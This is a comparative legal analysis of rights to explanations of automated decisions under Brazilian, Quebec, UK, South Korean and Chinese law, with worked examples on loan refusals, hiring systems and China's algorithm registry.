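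In a case about whether an Uber driver was an employee, a lower labour court ordered an expert to examine how the company's algorithm worked. A justice of the Superior Labour Court suspended the examination in 2021 after Uber argued that it would expose trade secrets. The examination could have revealed much more than a letter to the driver, but it would also have required far more from the company.

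Together, these rulings give people fairly good access to the data behind a decision and, for drivers, to the details of the alleged misconduct. They don't establish that a lender must calculate how much each fact contributed to a refusal.

### What the data protection authority has required

The ANPD could define "criteria and procedures" by regulation. It consulted the public on AI and the review of automated decisions in late 2024, but it doesn't appear to have issued a binding rule on Article 20 since. TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), a law firm's review from August, mentions no such rule and describes a regulatory sandbox as the ANPD's response to the lack of an AI law.

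In the sandbox, three companies test AI systems under the ANPD's supervision. One works on the security of autonomous agents, one on railway management and one on medical AI. The first cycle began in March 2026 and mostly dealt with setting up test environments. Later cycles were to cover transparency, among other subjects, before the sandbox closed in December. None of the three products makes loan decisions, so the results may have little relevance to credit refusals.

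The ANPD has been firmer about notices, which don't require interpretability. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train its AI models, partly because the company hadn't explained this use clearly enough to users. It lifted the order the next month, after Meta agreed to notify users and make it easier to object.

Other Brazilian regulators have written explainability into their own rules. In 2025, Anatel, the telecommunications regulator, made "transparency and explainability" one of eight mandatory principles for AI. According to TozziniFreire, telecoms companies must observe the principles in customer service, fraud detection and other uses. But a principle is hard to enforce if it doesn't specify who should receive an explanation or what it should explain. A company could probably comply by adopting a policy that endorses explainability.

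The Brazil chapter of Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), written by a law firm as part of a guide for businesses, says that existing law already calls for more than this. According to the chapter, people affected by a decision may need enough information to contest it, and a generic public description of a model will rarely be sufficient. This is sensible advice for a company that expects a lawsuit, but until the ANPD or a higher court adopts this view, a bank can defend a generic answer as a literal reading of paragraph 1.

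### Bill 2338/2023

The Senate's text of bill 2338/2023 would give everyone who deals with an AI system the right to know that they are doing so, apart from narrow exceptions. People affected by a high-risk system would get further rights:

- an explanation of the system's decision, recommendation or prediction
- the ability to contest the result and request a review
- human review, taking into account the context, the risk and the state of the art

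Because the bill also covers recommendations and predictions, the duty to explain would apply even when a person makes the final decision. A bank could no longer avoid it by having an employee approve refusals in batches. The obligations fall on "AI agents", the bill's term for companies that develop, distribute or deploy a system. The bank would be the deployer, and the applicant would presumably ask it first for an explanation.

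The explanation would have to be free, in plain language and sufficient for the person to understand the result. The company would have a reasonable time to provide it, depending on the system's complexity, and could still protect trade secrets.

The original 2023 draft was more precise. It required the explanation to include the criteria for the decision and, where appropriate, how they were weighted in the person's case. A bank would have needed something like a feature attribution to supply those weights. A requirement for "sufficient" information is easier to meet, but it also makes it easier for a company to disclose little. The promise of human review is also weaker, because a company could argue that the state of the art didn't allow a meaningful review.

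The rights may not apply to the loan applicant. The 2023 draft named credit scoring as a high-risk use, but the Senate appears to have dropped that entry. The Senate's list does include decisions about access to essential public and private services, so coverage might depend on whether a regulator considers a personal loan essential. The list explicitly includes recruitment and the evaluation of workers, so a platform driver has a stronger claim than a borrower.

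None of this is law yet. The Senate approved the text unanimously on 10 December 2024. The official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), shows that it went to the Chamber of Deputies in March 2025. A special Chamber committee held 12 public hearings between May and September 2025, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025). The committee's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was due to present an opinion on 19 May 2026, and the full Chamber was to vote eight days later. TozziniFreire reports that political deadlock, disagreement about the text and the approaching elections delayed both.

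In June, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, made a vote conditional on agreement with the Senate, as Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* reported. Any changes the Chamber makes have to go back to the Senate, which is one reason to seek agreement. By July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

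On 5 November, after the presidential run-off of 25 October, Caldero (2026), in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, still described bill 2338 as a bill in the Chamber. The Chamber passed a digital markets bill in early December (Câmara dos Deputados, *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*), but that is a separate proposal about competition. There is no sign that the Chamber had voted on bill 2338 by then. Bill 2338 should survive the change of Congress in February 2027, because the Chamber's rules, which usually clear unfinished bills, exempt those that began in the Senate.

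The text may change a good deal before any vote. Chambers lists risk classification and the division of duties along the supply chain among the points still under discussion. A separate consumer bill, which a Chamber committee approved in June 2026, also includes a right to human review of automated decisions, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). Either bill could therefore restore the guarantee that Bolsonaro vetoed, though it is possible that neither will.

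### How Quebec and the UK word the duty

Section 12.1 of Quebec's private-sector privacy law has applied since September 2023. A business that makes a decision exclusively by automated processing must tell the person so no later than when it announces the decision. If the person asks, the business must also tell them what personal information it used, "the reasons and the principal factors and parameters that led to the decision", and that they have the right to have the information corrected. It must also let the person put their case to an employee who can review the decision.

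The words "that led to the decision" require an account of what caused this particular result, which a list of general criteria can't provide. The word "parameters" is less clear. To an engineer, a model's parameters are the numbers set during training, and a large language model has billions of them. Legislators presumably meant something closer to the settings that mattered, such as the bank's cut-off of 0.6.

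The UK used to restrict solely automated decisions much as the EU does. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed this for most personal data, but kept tighter limits for sensitive categories such as health. Companies may now make significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards, which include giving people information about the decisions and letting them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful" human involvement, so a bank whose staff approve refusals in batches would probably still have to provide these safeguards.

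The Act doesn't require "reasons" or "principal factors". A separate right of access covers meaningful information about the logic involved, and the ICO's guidance supplies much of the detail by setting out six types of explanation. A bank that followed the guidance fully would give the applicant a rationale. But the guidance isn't binding, so a bank that supplied only information about its data and the person responsible for the system would depart from recommended practice without necessarily breaking the law.

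### The same refusal under each wording

Suppose the bank adds one sentence at a time to its letter to the applicant with high debt and arrears. The table shows what each sentence achieves.

| Content of the letter | Brazil, LGPD Article 20 | Quebec, section 12.1 | UK Act and ICO guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Our automated system considers income, debt and payment history" | Arguably enough | Not enough | Some information, but no rationale |
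| The applicant's own figures and where they came from | Enough for the STJ's 2014 ruling | Covers the information used | A data explanation |
| "High debt and arrears were the main factors in your refusal" | Required only on a strict reading | Required | A rationale explanation |
| "Clearing either one would have led to approval" | Not expressly required | Not expressly required | Useful for a rationale, but not a statutory requirement |

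The letter's opening sentence is true, but it would be the same for every refused applicant. If Article 20 requires no more than this, the duty can be met without giving the reasons for a decision. Adding the applicant's figures makes the letter specific to one person but still doesn't explain how those figures led to the refusal.

The bank has to analyse its model to name the main factors. It can read them directly from this small model, but with a forest of several hundred trees it would probably use SHAP. Quebec's wording doesn't specify a method or reference population. SHAP's ranking of debt and arrears depends on that population, so a letter listing only the top factor could comply on its face while naming whichever one the bank's choice of population favoured. Section 12.1 refers to "factors" in the plural, which is a good reason to name both.

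None of the wordings expressly requires a counterfactual, but a counterfactual might be the most useful sentence in the letter. It is also the easiest to check, so a regulator in Quebec could reasonably treat it as evidence that the stated factors "led to the decision". The Brazilian bill's requirement that the person understand the result could support the same approach.

The right to make representations is more valuable when the letter names the factors. An applicant who knows that arrears counted against them can send proof that they paid on time. With only the opening sentence, they would have to guess what to dispute, and a reviewer with no better explanation than the applicant may approve the original result.

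### If a language model made the decision

The general description is easier to write if the bank replaces the small model with a language model that reads the whole application. The bank can then disclose the instructions it gave the model, such as "refuse applicants who are unlikely to repay", as its criteria. This would be an accurate answer under a loose reading of Article 20. But the model may have given weight to something that isn't in the instructions, such as spelling mistakes in a hardship letter.

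A language model also makes it harder for the bank to state which personal information it used. A points table uses only the inputs it lists, but a language model receives the entire letter, and the bank can't easily tell which parts affected the answer. The model may also infer a fact the applicant never mentioned, such as nationality. If this inference affected the refusal, section 12.1 arguably covers it, but the bank may not know the model made it.

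Quebec's requirement for reasons then becomes hard to meet. The model's own explanation isn't enough without further evidence, such as repeated runs with and without a given fact. If the model refused the application 19 times out of 20 with the debt in the file and 5 times out of 20 without it, the bank could honestly call the debt a principal factor, although it would have tested only the factors that somebody thought of.

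The small credit model gives 0.9 however often the bank runs it, but a language model may answer differently each time, so an automated review may change the outcome just by running the model again. If the model refuses a certain application 80% of the time, one automated review has a 20% chance of reversing the refusal, and two reviews have a 36% chance of doing so at least once. The reversal would be luck rather than a correction, and another applicant with the same file could still be refused.

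A bank that rents its model has less access to it. Chambers notes that a company may remain legally responsible for a system without having the information needed to explain or audit it, and recommends contracts that cover logging, audit support and notice of material changes. Such terms would help a bank repeat its tests on the version of the model that refused the applicant, but they wouldn't make the model's stated reasons an accurate account of how it reached the decision.

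### Trade secrets

Lenders argue that a detailed explanation could reveal a model that was expensive to develop, and in some cases it could. If a model adds up 30 inputs with fixed weights, a competitor who obtained exact scores for 31 well-chosen applications could solve for every weight and the starting value. A points table printed in a refusal letter would reveal the whole model. The secrecy argument is therefore strongest for the models that are easiest to explain, and a broad secrecy exception gives lenders another reason to prefer opaque ones.

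Most applicants, however, don't need the weights. A letter saying "Your arrears counted against you, and without them we would have approved the loan" discloses one fact about one case, and competitors already know that lenders dislike arrears. A rival could learn more from thousands of such letters, but it would have to collect them first, and banks could watch for bulk applications.

Lenders also worry that applicants will game the system, but how much this matters depends on which factors the model uses. An applicant who pays off a debt to get a loan has become a better risk, so the bank loses nothing by explaining that debt matters. The concern is more serious in fraud detection, where an explanation could help the next fraudster, or where a model relies on a proxy such as the type of phone someone uses. A lender with such a model has something to protect, but an applicant refused because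 of their phone also has a particularly strong interest in finding out.

The wording of an exception affects how much a company can withhold. Brazil's Article 20 includes an exception in the sentence that creates the duty, and bill 2338 would keep one. Quebec's section 12.1 has none, although a business could still argue that it may withhold a formula because the formula isn't one of the "principal factors".

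The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2025 on a case involving the credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, after a woman could not get a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month. The court held that a complex formula would not be an adequate explanation, and suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must show the disputed material to the relevant authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

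Brazil's audit power could work in a similar way, but it currently covers only discrimination. If legislators extended it to the accuracy of the reasons a bank gives, the ANPD could check those reasons without publishing the model. For the applicant with debt and arrears, an auditor with access to the model would need to run it only twice more, once without the debt and once without the arrears.

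## South Korea and explanation limited to what is technically feasible

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires explanations only as far as they are technically feasible, so a company may owe less information about a system that is harder to explain. This limit goes further than the one in Brazil's data protection law, which lets a company withhold trade secrets from an explanation. Article 34, the Korean Act's main provision on explanation, covers high-impact AI, meaning AI that may significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in listed fields such as lending, hiring and health care.

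Companies that offer high-impact AI must make and carry out a plan to explain the system's final results, the main criteria behind them and, in outline, the training data. The explanation is required only "within technically feasible limits", as Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* translates the phrase. The same article of the law also requires risk management, user protection, human supervision and records of these measures.

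A binding presidential decree requires companies to publish the main points of the plan, except trade secrets, and to keep their records for five years. Under a ministerial notice, companies should also make their systems explainable, but they can decide for themselves what users need to have explained. The Act only allows the minister to recommend that companies follow the notice. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, a non-binding guideline on the duties of high-impact AI operators, reproduces these provisions and suggests how to comply.

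### Which systems count as high-impact

Companies have to check before launch whether their system is high-impact. Andrew Eichen, writing for IAPP, describes the two-step test in the ministry's guidelines.

The company first checks whether it uses the AI in a listed field. In CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the list includes energy, drinking water, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport, student assessment and some public decisions. It also includes evaluations with a significant effect on a person's rights and obligations, "such as employment and loan assessments", so a credit scorer qualifies.

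The company then asks whether the system could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights. For decisions about individuals, the factors include whether the decision greatly changes the person's rights and whether they could recover from the harm. A system generally isn't high-impact if someone with proper authority substantively reviews its output and makes the final decision, but it probably is if the reviewer mostly approves whatever it recommends.

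A bank can therefore avoid Article 34 by having loan officers make the decisions. This is reasonable if the officers can give their own reasons, but an officer who sees only a risk score of 0.9 has little basis for disagreeing with it. A supervisor could test how much the score influences officers by having two groups review the same 100 borderline applications. Suppose the first group sees only the files and approves 30, while the second also sees a high risk score on every file and approves 4. The score would account for most of the difference, and the bank would have difficulty calling the review substantive.

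A company that is unsure can ask the ministry to confirm a system's status, although Eichen notes that the answer doesn't bind a court.

A bank that builds its own model might also argue that the Act doesn't apply to it. The duties fall on businesses that "provide" AI, or products and services that use it. The lawyer Kang Ji-won raised this problem at a seminar in Seoul on 16 November, according to *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026). The bank could say that it provides loans and only uses the AI internally, which would make it neither a developer nor a deployer. Kang didn't endorse this reading and wanted the law clarified to rule it out.

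### From the developer's records to the applicant's letter

The guideline divides the work between developers, which make the AI, and deployers (the Act's "AI-using business operators"), which use it to offer products or services. The developer documents how the system works, what it can do and where it fails. It also records the format, size, collection and preparation of the training data, but it can decide how much of this to show deployers and users.

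The deployer uses this material to write the explanation plan, then publishes details such as the responsible department and the procedure for requests. The Ministry of Science and ICT illustrates the procedure with a fictional medical product, Med-AI:

1. Customer service receives a question about a result and passes it to the product team.
2. The product team retrieves the original image and the system's logs.
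3. Developers identify the main grounds for the result, for example with a heat map of the areas the model focused on.
4. Staff write a report in ordinary language, and lawyers can check it for trade secrets.
5. Customer service sends the report and asks whether the user understood it.

The guideline recommends explaining each decision that substantively affects someone's rights. For less important outputs, a general account of the system is enough. This is clearer than Brazil's "criteria and procedures", because under the guideline someone refused a loan should get an explanation of their own case. But a company that gave only a general account could point out that the guideline isn't binding and that the notice lets it choose what to explain.

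The sample reply also contains what is presumably a drafting error. The guideline describes Med-AI as a tool that looks for signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays, but the reply tells the user that the image resembled those of patients with confirmed lung cancer. A real company could easily make the same mistake if its staff wrote explanations from templates.

The guideline's checklist would not necessarily catch it. Twelve of its questions concern explanation, such as whether the company documented its data, reviewed the plan internally and followed its own procedure. None is about whether the explanation matches what the model did. In the guideline's completed example, the company answers yes to all twelve.

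The decree also treats a deployer as having taken the required measures on explanation if the developer has already taken them and the deployer hasn't significantly changed the system. Eichen thinks the deployer still has to adapt those measures to its own setting. The decree lets the deployer ask the developer for any further information it needs, but the developer only has to try to cooperate. A small bank using a scoring system it bought could therefore have a compliant plan and still struggle to answer an unusual question.

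### What the feasibility clause excuses

The Act doesn't specify who decides what is technically feasible. The company decides first, because it writes the plan. According to Shin & Kim, the minister can then investigate a suspected breach, including after a complaint. A court might eventually have to settle a dispute.

The effect of the clause depends on what counts as an explanation. A bank can nearly always produce something, since SHAP will return numbers for almost any scorer and a language model will write a reason on request. If that is enough, the clause excuses hardly anyone, but the duty achieves very little. Requiring explanations to be faithful to the model would make the duty much more useful, but the clause would then excuse many systems, including most large language models. The text of Article 34 doesn't settle which reading is right.

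It is also unclear whether the standard rises as methods improve. The notice tells companies to review their documents regularly so they can apply the latest technology and methods. This suggests that a bank excused in 2026 because it cannot explain a language model's decision could lose that excuse in 2028 if someone invents a reliable way to extract the model's reasons.

However, the guideline calls for clear documentation from developers only as far as is feasible "technically and in staffing". If the same standard applied to explanations of individual decisions, a lender without a data scientist might be excused from running TreeSHAP, which a larger competitor can run for almost nothing. A fairer test would be whether the lender could reasonably have hired someone to run it.

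### Whether an opaque model lowers the duty

Read literally, the clause gives a bank an incentive to choose a model that it can't explain. A bank with a points table can feasibly explain every refusal in full. If it replaces the table with a neural network, full explanation may no longer be feasible, and the bank may have to explain less to its applicants. Article 34 doesn't require the bank to show that it needed the network.

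This reading can be disputed, because the notice requires companies to secure explainability, which could include choosing a suitable model. The Ministry of Science and ICT also gives "adopting a new algorithm" to make a model more interpretable as an example of reducing risk. A supervisor could therefore ask what is feasible for the task instead of for the chosen model. If a readable model did as well as the network on the bank's own loans, as one did on the German Credit data, the bank would find it hard to justify using the network.

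Under the guideline, a company that built its own model should know which inputs influenced a result and base its explanation on them. A company that uses an open-source model should instead record the model's name and version and warn users about limitations such as poor performance in Korean.

This seems too lenient. The company may not know how someone else trained the model, but it has the weights, so it can still test the model and study its internal workings.

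### The duty applied to two systems

It is hard to argue that explaining a credit scorer built from boosted trees is technically infeasible, because SHAP values and counterfactuals take little computation. The guideline's template includes a sample entry in which a company applies SHAP to every decision and generates reports automatically, although the sample product detects faulty car parts rather than scoring credit.

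The template doesn't require a bank to state the reference population, so the bank could still influence which factor comes first. Even so, companies can meet the duty for this kind of system, and the explanation would be useful. The risk is that they publish a plan and then send every applicant the same general paragraph.

The situation is much worse for language models. The guideline's longest example is AI-Career, a fictional hiring system that screens CVs, analyses video interviews and makes the final decision automatically. A language model assesses the text of the candidates' answers, and a retrieval step finds "evidence sentences" to highlight as grounds for the result.

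A highlighted sentence may not have affected the score. If a candidate scores 40 for teamwork, a search will probably find a sentence in the interview that seems to fit a low score. To check, the company could delete that sentence and score the answer again. If the score rises to 65, the sentence probably mattered, but if it stays at 40, the explanation is doubtful. AI-Career's planned tests check whether the highlights display properly and help users, but don't include this experiment.

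According to their description, the training data record how similar each candidate's answer was to a reference answer, so the model has probably learned to reward that similarity. The highlights could miss this reason, since a rejected candidate might see a highlighted sentence about a past project without learning that the system preferred answers closer to the reference.

When the system can't find an evidence sentence, AI-Career omits the explanation and shows the operator an error message, but the example doesn't require the company to suspend the rejection. The candidate can object and get a human review, though without knowing what to dispute. It would be safer to have a person review every such case before the rejection goes out, as a compensating control for the missing explanation.

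If a bank builds a general-purpose language model into its own lending system, the guideline treats the bank as a developer. The bank would then have to outline training data that its supplier may never have described. For open-source models, the guideline suggests recording unknown data by type, such as "public data" or "third-party licence". Those labels would fit a great many language models, so disclosures under this part of the duty can easily be uninformative.

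### Rights under the personal data and credit laws

South Korea gave individuals rights to an explanation before the AI Basic Act, and these remain important for a refused borrower.

| Law | When it applies | What the borrower can get |
|---|---|---|
| AI Basic Act, Article 34 | The lender provides high-impact AI, or a service that uses it | What the company's explanation plan offers |
| Personal Information Protection Act, Article 37-2 | A fully automated decision has a major effect on the person's rights or duties | An explanation or review and, in some cases, the right to refuse the decision |
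| Credit Information Act, Article 36-2 | A company evaluates the person's credit automatically | The result, the main criteria and an outline of the information used, with a chance to correct it |

Article 37-2 took effect on 15 March 2024. Two months later, the data protection authority proposed detailed rules on how companies should handle refusals and requests for explanation or review, according to Hwawoo's *개인정보위, 「자동화된 결정에 대한 조치기준」 행정예고* (2024). The decree under the Act requires an explanation to cover how the main types of personal data affected the decision. This is closer to Quebec's "factors that led to the decision" than Article 34 is.

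Article 37-2 of the data protection law has no feasibility clause, although a company can decline a request for a justifiable reason. A bank that uses a language model might therefore satisfy Article 34 with a vague explanation and still owe the applicant a better one under Article 37-2. The bank could argue that technical difficulty is a justifiable reason, but it would have to defend that argument against an applicant with an individual right to an explanation.

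Article 37-2 covers only fully automated decisions. A bank whose officers make a substantive final decision could escape both this article and Article 34. The credit law, however, applies to the automated evaluation. If a computer produces the score without staff involvement, the borrower can ask about the score even if an officer later refused the loan.

The credit law also covers data more useful to an applicant. Article 34 of the AI Basic Act requires an outline of the data used to train the model, which might reveal that most of the examples came from salaried men. Article 36-2 of the credit law covers the information used to evaluate the individual applicant, which could reveal that arrears on their record belong to somebody else, an error they can act on immediately.

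In April 2023, South Korea's Financial Services Commission (FSC, 2023) introduced a verification system for AI credit scoring. It examines whether credit bureaus manage their data properly and have chosen their algorithms and variables reasonably. Reviewing the choice of algorithm could address needless opacity before any applicant asks for an explanation, which Article 34 doesn't clearly do. However, the system covers credit bureaus, so a bank's own scoring model may not get the same scrutiny.

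### Penalties

The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* puts the maximum fine at 30 million won, or about $21,000. Companies can be fined for failing to notify users about AI, failing to appoint a required domestic representative or ignoring a corrective order. The ministry could fine a company over a poor explanation only if it first found a breach of Article 34 and ordered the company to correct it, and the company then disobeyed.

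Even then, the fine would barely affect a large company. One of the thresholds at which a foreign company must appoint a representative is annual revenue of 1 trillion won, and the maximum fine is 0.003% of that amount. A corrective order is the more serious threat, because it would cost a bank far more to stop using its scorer.

The ministry also promised a one-year grace period before it imposes fines. Eichen points out that the ministry can still issue corrective orders during this time. The grace period is therefore still in effect in December 2026, and the first year provides little evidence of how strictly the ministry will interpret "technically feasible".

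### Disputes over scope and pending amendments

Civil-society critics mainly objected that the Act would cover too little. The government could have added fields to the high-impact list by decree, but the draft decree added none, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash*. Hyundai Steel, for example, had deployed robotic patrol dogs at a plant in Dangjin. Critics saw them as a way to monitor workers, but the system was unlikely to count as high-impact, so a worker disciplined because of such a system might get no explanation under Article 34.

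Industry groups complained that the rules were vague. CCIA (2025), which represents technology companies, argued in its comments on the draft decree that the term "AI business operator" was too broad and that developers and deployers needed clearly separate duties. In December 2025, the software association BSA (2025) repeated its request for more detail so that companies could comply predictably.

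The government partly addressed the industry's complaint. The guidelines assign most tasks to either the developer or the deployer, and the decree spares deployers from repeating some of the developer's work. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* dates the guidelines to the day the Act took effect. On 16 November 2026, a ZDNet Korea headline reported the government as saying it would improve the Act to support business innovation, which suggests that easing the burden on companies was still a priority.

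Uncertainty about the Act's scope has lasted through its first year. At the November seminar, Kang asked whether "loan assessments" extended to insurance pricing or automated investing, and how the Act treated personnel decisions after hiring. It was also hard to classify a system that gives an employee a score to consider. Some companies were considering their own medium-risk category for systems that could harm consumers without being high-impact. According to 김, Jung Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service said at the same event that the Act did too little to help people obtain compensation, but wanted the effects of any new regulation assessed first.

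Legislators had already proposed many changes by then. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. On 7 August, seven were before the responsible committee and two were open for public comment. One, from Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party and other members, would extend the high-impact category to AI that significantly influences job placement, task allocation or personnel management.

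That bill would address part of the civil-society criticism and one of Kang's questions. More workers would be entitled to an explanation, but an employer could still decide what to explain and claim anything further was infeasible. None of the bills that 안 describes would define technical feasibility or require companies to test their explanations against the model.

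## China and the filing of algorithms with the state

In South Korea, a company writes its own explanation plan and publishes the main points. China requires many internet companies to send information about their algorithms to the government as well, which is called algorithm filing. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, keeps the registry and publishes part of each entry.

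The rules behind the registry took effect on 1 March 2022. They apply to online services that use algorithms to recommend, rank, filter or generate information, or to dispatch workers such as delivery riders. A short-video feed is a typical case. The rules probably don't cover a bank that only scores loan applications, so a refused applicant would turn to China's Personal Information Protection Law instead.

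### The 2022 provisions

Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, translated the rules into English. Four articles deal directly with transparency:

| Article | What it requires of the company | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Nothing binding, but the state encourages clearer rules for search, ranking and display | Users |
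| 16 | A clear notice that an algorithm is in use, and publication of its basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms | Users and the public |
| 17 | An off switch, control over user tags, and an explanation where an algorithm has a major influence on a user's rights and interests | The affected user |
| 24 | A filing, if the service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" | The CAC |

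Only Article 12 mentions explainability. The translation has "understandability", but engineers use the original Chinese term, 可解释性, for explainability. A company that ignores this article faces no penalty. Breaching any of the other three can lead to a warning and an order to correct the problem. If the company refuses or the case is serious, the authorities can fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or roughly $1,500 to $15,000.

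*中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, by the Han Kun lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026), summarises the duty to inform users as explaining the "basic logic" of recommendations. A platform can do that by showing every user the same page, so a user can't learn from it why a particular video appeared.

The tags in Article 17 are more useful. If an app has tagged someone as interested in cars, the user can delete the tag and see whether the recommendations change. If car videos drop from 30 in every 100 to 5, the tag evidently affected the recommendations. If they stay at 30, the app is probably inferring the interest from something else, such as viewing history, and deleting the tag does little.

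Article 17 also requires an explanation in serious cases, but it doesn't specify what the explanation must contain or how soon the user must get it.

### One filing from start to finish

Suppose a company launches a short-video app that anyone can post to. The filing would go roughly like this:

1. Within ten working days of launch, the company enters its name, the type of service and the type of algorithm in the CAC's online system. It also proposes the text for the public entry.
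2. It names each dataset used to train the model, with its source, and declares whether the inputs include biometric or other personal information.
3. It uploads an assessment of the algorithm's security, which it has written itself.
4. If the documents are complete, the CAC has 30 working days to grant the filing, issue a number and publish the entry.
5. The company displays the number in its app, with a link to the entry. It must report any change to the filed information within ten working days.

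The details in the second and third steps come from screenshots in the registry's user manual, which Sheehan and Du (2022) studied in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*. The form also has sections on the algorithm's strategy and risks, but the manual doesn't show those pages.

The public sees much less than the regulator does. Sheehan and Du found that most of the first 30 filings the CAC released, in August 2022, were one page long, with six short answers.

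| Information | In the public entry | Filed with the CAC |
|---|---|---|
| General description of the mechanism | Yes | Yes |
| Names and sources of training datasets | No | Yes |
| Whether inputs include personal information | No | Yes |
| Security self-assessment | No | Yes |
| The underlying code | No | Apparently not |

One of those entries describes the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social network similar to X. According to Sheehan and Du, the algorithm adds "search popularity, discussion popularity, and dissemination popularity" and multiplies the total by an "interaction rate coefficient". If one topic scores 50, 30 and 20 with a coefficient of 1.5, it gets 150 points. If another scores 80, 40 and 20 with a coefficient of 1, it gets 140 and ranks lower, even though it scores higher on two of the three measures.

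Users learn from this that interaction can outweigh popularity. But they can't reproduce the list, because the description omits the period over which Weibo counts searches and how it calculates the coefficient. Sheehan and Du remark that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could more or less have guessed the description.

The formula may also be incomplete. Article 11 of the provisions requires platforms to set up ways for staff to intervene, and to promote content that fits "mainstream value orientations" in prominent places, including hot searches. A topic could therefore be near the top because an employee put it there, and the formula would then give a plausible but wrong explanation of its position.

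A company risks little by filing a vague description. Under Article 25, the regulator grants a filing when the materials are complete, and Article 33 penalises hidden facts and false materials. Weibo's description could be true and still reveal almost nothing, which makes the public part of the filing duty nearly meaningless. An inspector can, however, check the list of datasets against the company's storage and purchase records.

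### The second filing for language models

Generative AI services have had their own rules, the Interim Measures, since August 2023. Article 17 repeats the requirement that providers file their algorithms if their services could influence public opinion. Article 19 requires providers to cooperate with inspections and, when inspectors ask, to explain the sources, scale and types of their training data, their labelling rules and the mechanisms of their algorithms.

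Users have no part in this exchange between inspector and provider. The provider can answer questions about data from its records, if it kept them. Questions about "mechanisms" are harder to answer, because the measures don't make clear whether an inspector may demand only a general description of how the model works or also the reasons for a particular answer.

In practice the government has added a second, much tougher filing. Bit Wise's pseudonymous article *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, describes the original filing as largely a formality. For public chatbots and image generators, the authorities then start a separate "large model" registration. The company submits a security self-assessment, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions, and creates test accounts so that officials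 can try the model before launch.

Officials may send the company back to adjust the model several times. Bit Wise's sources agreed that content control was the main concern. Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*, an extract from a news report, adds that developers must show how they avoid 31 categories of risk, including age and gender discrimination and "violating core socialist values". The CAC's local office forwards the application to its central office for final approval.

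None of this requires explaining why the model writes what it does. The authorities check whether its outputs are acceptable, which they can do without understanding how it works internally.

### Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law

Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair. If such a decision has a major influence on someone's rights and interests, that person can demand an explanation and refuse to have the matter decided by automated means alone, whether or not the algorithm is in the registry.

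An applicant refused automatically by a bank could ask for an explanation and then insist that an employee decide, which Brazil's law doesn't guarantee. Unlike in Brazil, however, the applicant has to show that the decision had a major influence. A refused mortgage would presumably qualify, but a lower limit on a store card might not.

The rights apply to public bodies too, according to *China* (2026), a survey of automated administration published in the *Italian Journal of Public Law*. Wang notes in *The Legal Systems Selected for Comparison* that no national statute defines automated administrative decisions. A person refused a permit by a computer may therefore have a right to an explanation without any rules specific to that situation.

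Article 24 is less specific than Quebec's law, because it doesn't mention "principal factors". A bank could try to satisfy it with a paragraph about its general approach to risk. In *算法解释规则的司法续造与审查*, 刘 and 赵 (2024), who work at a district court in Shanghai, consider the provision vague and courts' review of explanations disorderly. They propose that judges ask in turn whether the decision had a major influence, whether the content of the explanation was lawful and reasonable, how much detail the situation called for, and what liability follows if the explanation falls short.

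The third question would matter most to the applicant, because it would let a judge demand more detail about a mortgage decision than about a film recommendation. But a judge could go through all four questions without finding out whether the explanation was faithful to the model.

### A user who demanded an explanation in court

A user named Tang posted a little over 200 characters of advice on an online platform, including that students should learn to drive during a long holiday. The platform's software flagged the post as AI-generated text that Tang had failed to label. The platform hid the post and barred Tang from posting for a day. Tang appealed to the platform without success, then sued for breach of contract.

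The Beijing Internet Court ruled for Tang and included the case in its *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), a collection of eight model cases on AI. The judges accepted that a platform may use software to look for AI-written posts, and said that users should normally offer some proof of their own work, such as a draft. But nobody keeps drafts of a spontaneous reply, and the platform controlled both the software and the decision on the post, so it had to justify that decision.

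The platform submitted the detector's algorithm filing. According to the translation in China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence*, the court held that the filing's "relevance to the dispute could not be confirmed". The platform also said that an employee had reviewed the post, but the court found no scientific basis for the reviewer's standard, which was whether the text showed very obvious human emotion. It ordered the platform to restore the post and delete the record of the violation, and the platform later withdrew its appeal.

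The filing failed as evidence because it described the detector in general, while Tang wanted to know about one post. Even a good general description would not have settled that. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written posts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If 500 of 10,000 posts come from AI, it would flag 450 of those and 95 written by people, so about one flagged post in six would be a mistake. Neither the filing nor the error rate could show whether Tang's post was one of them.

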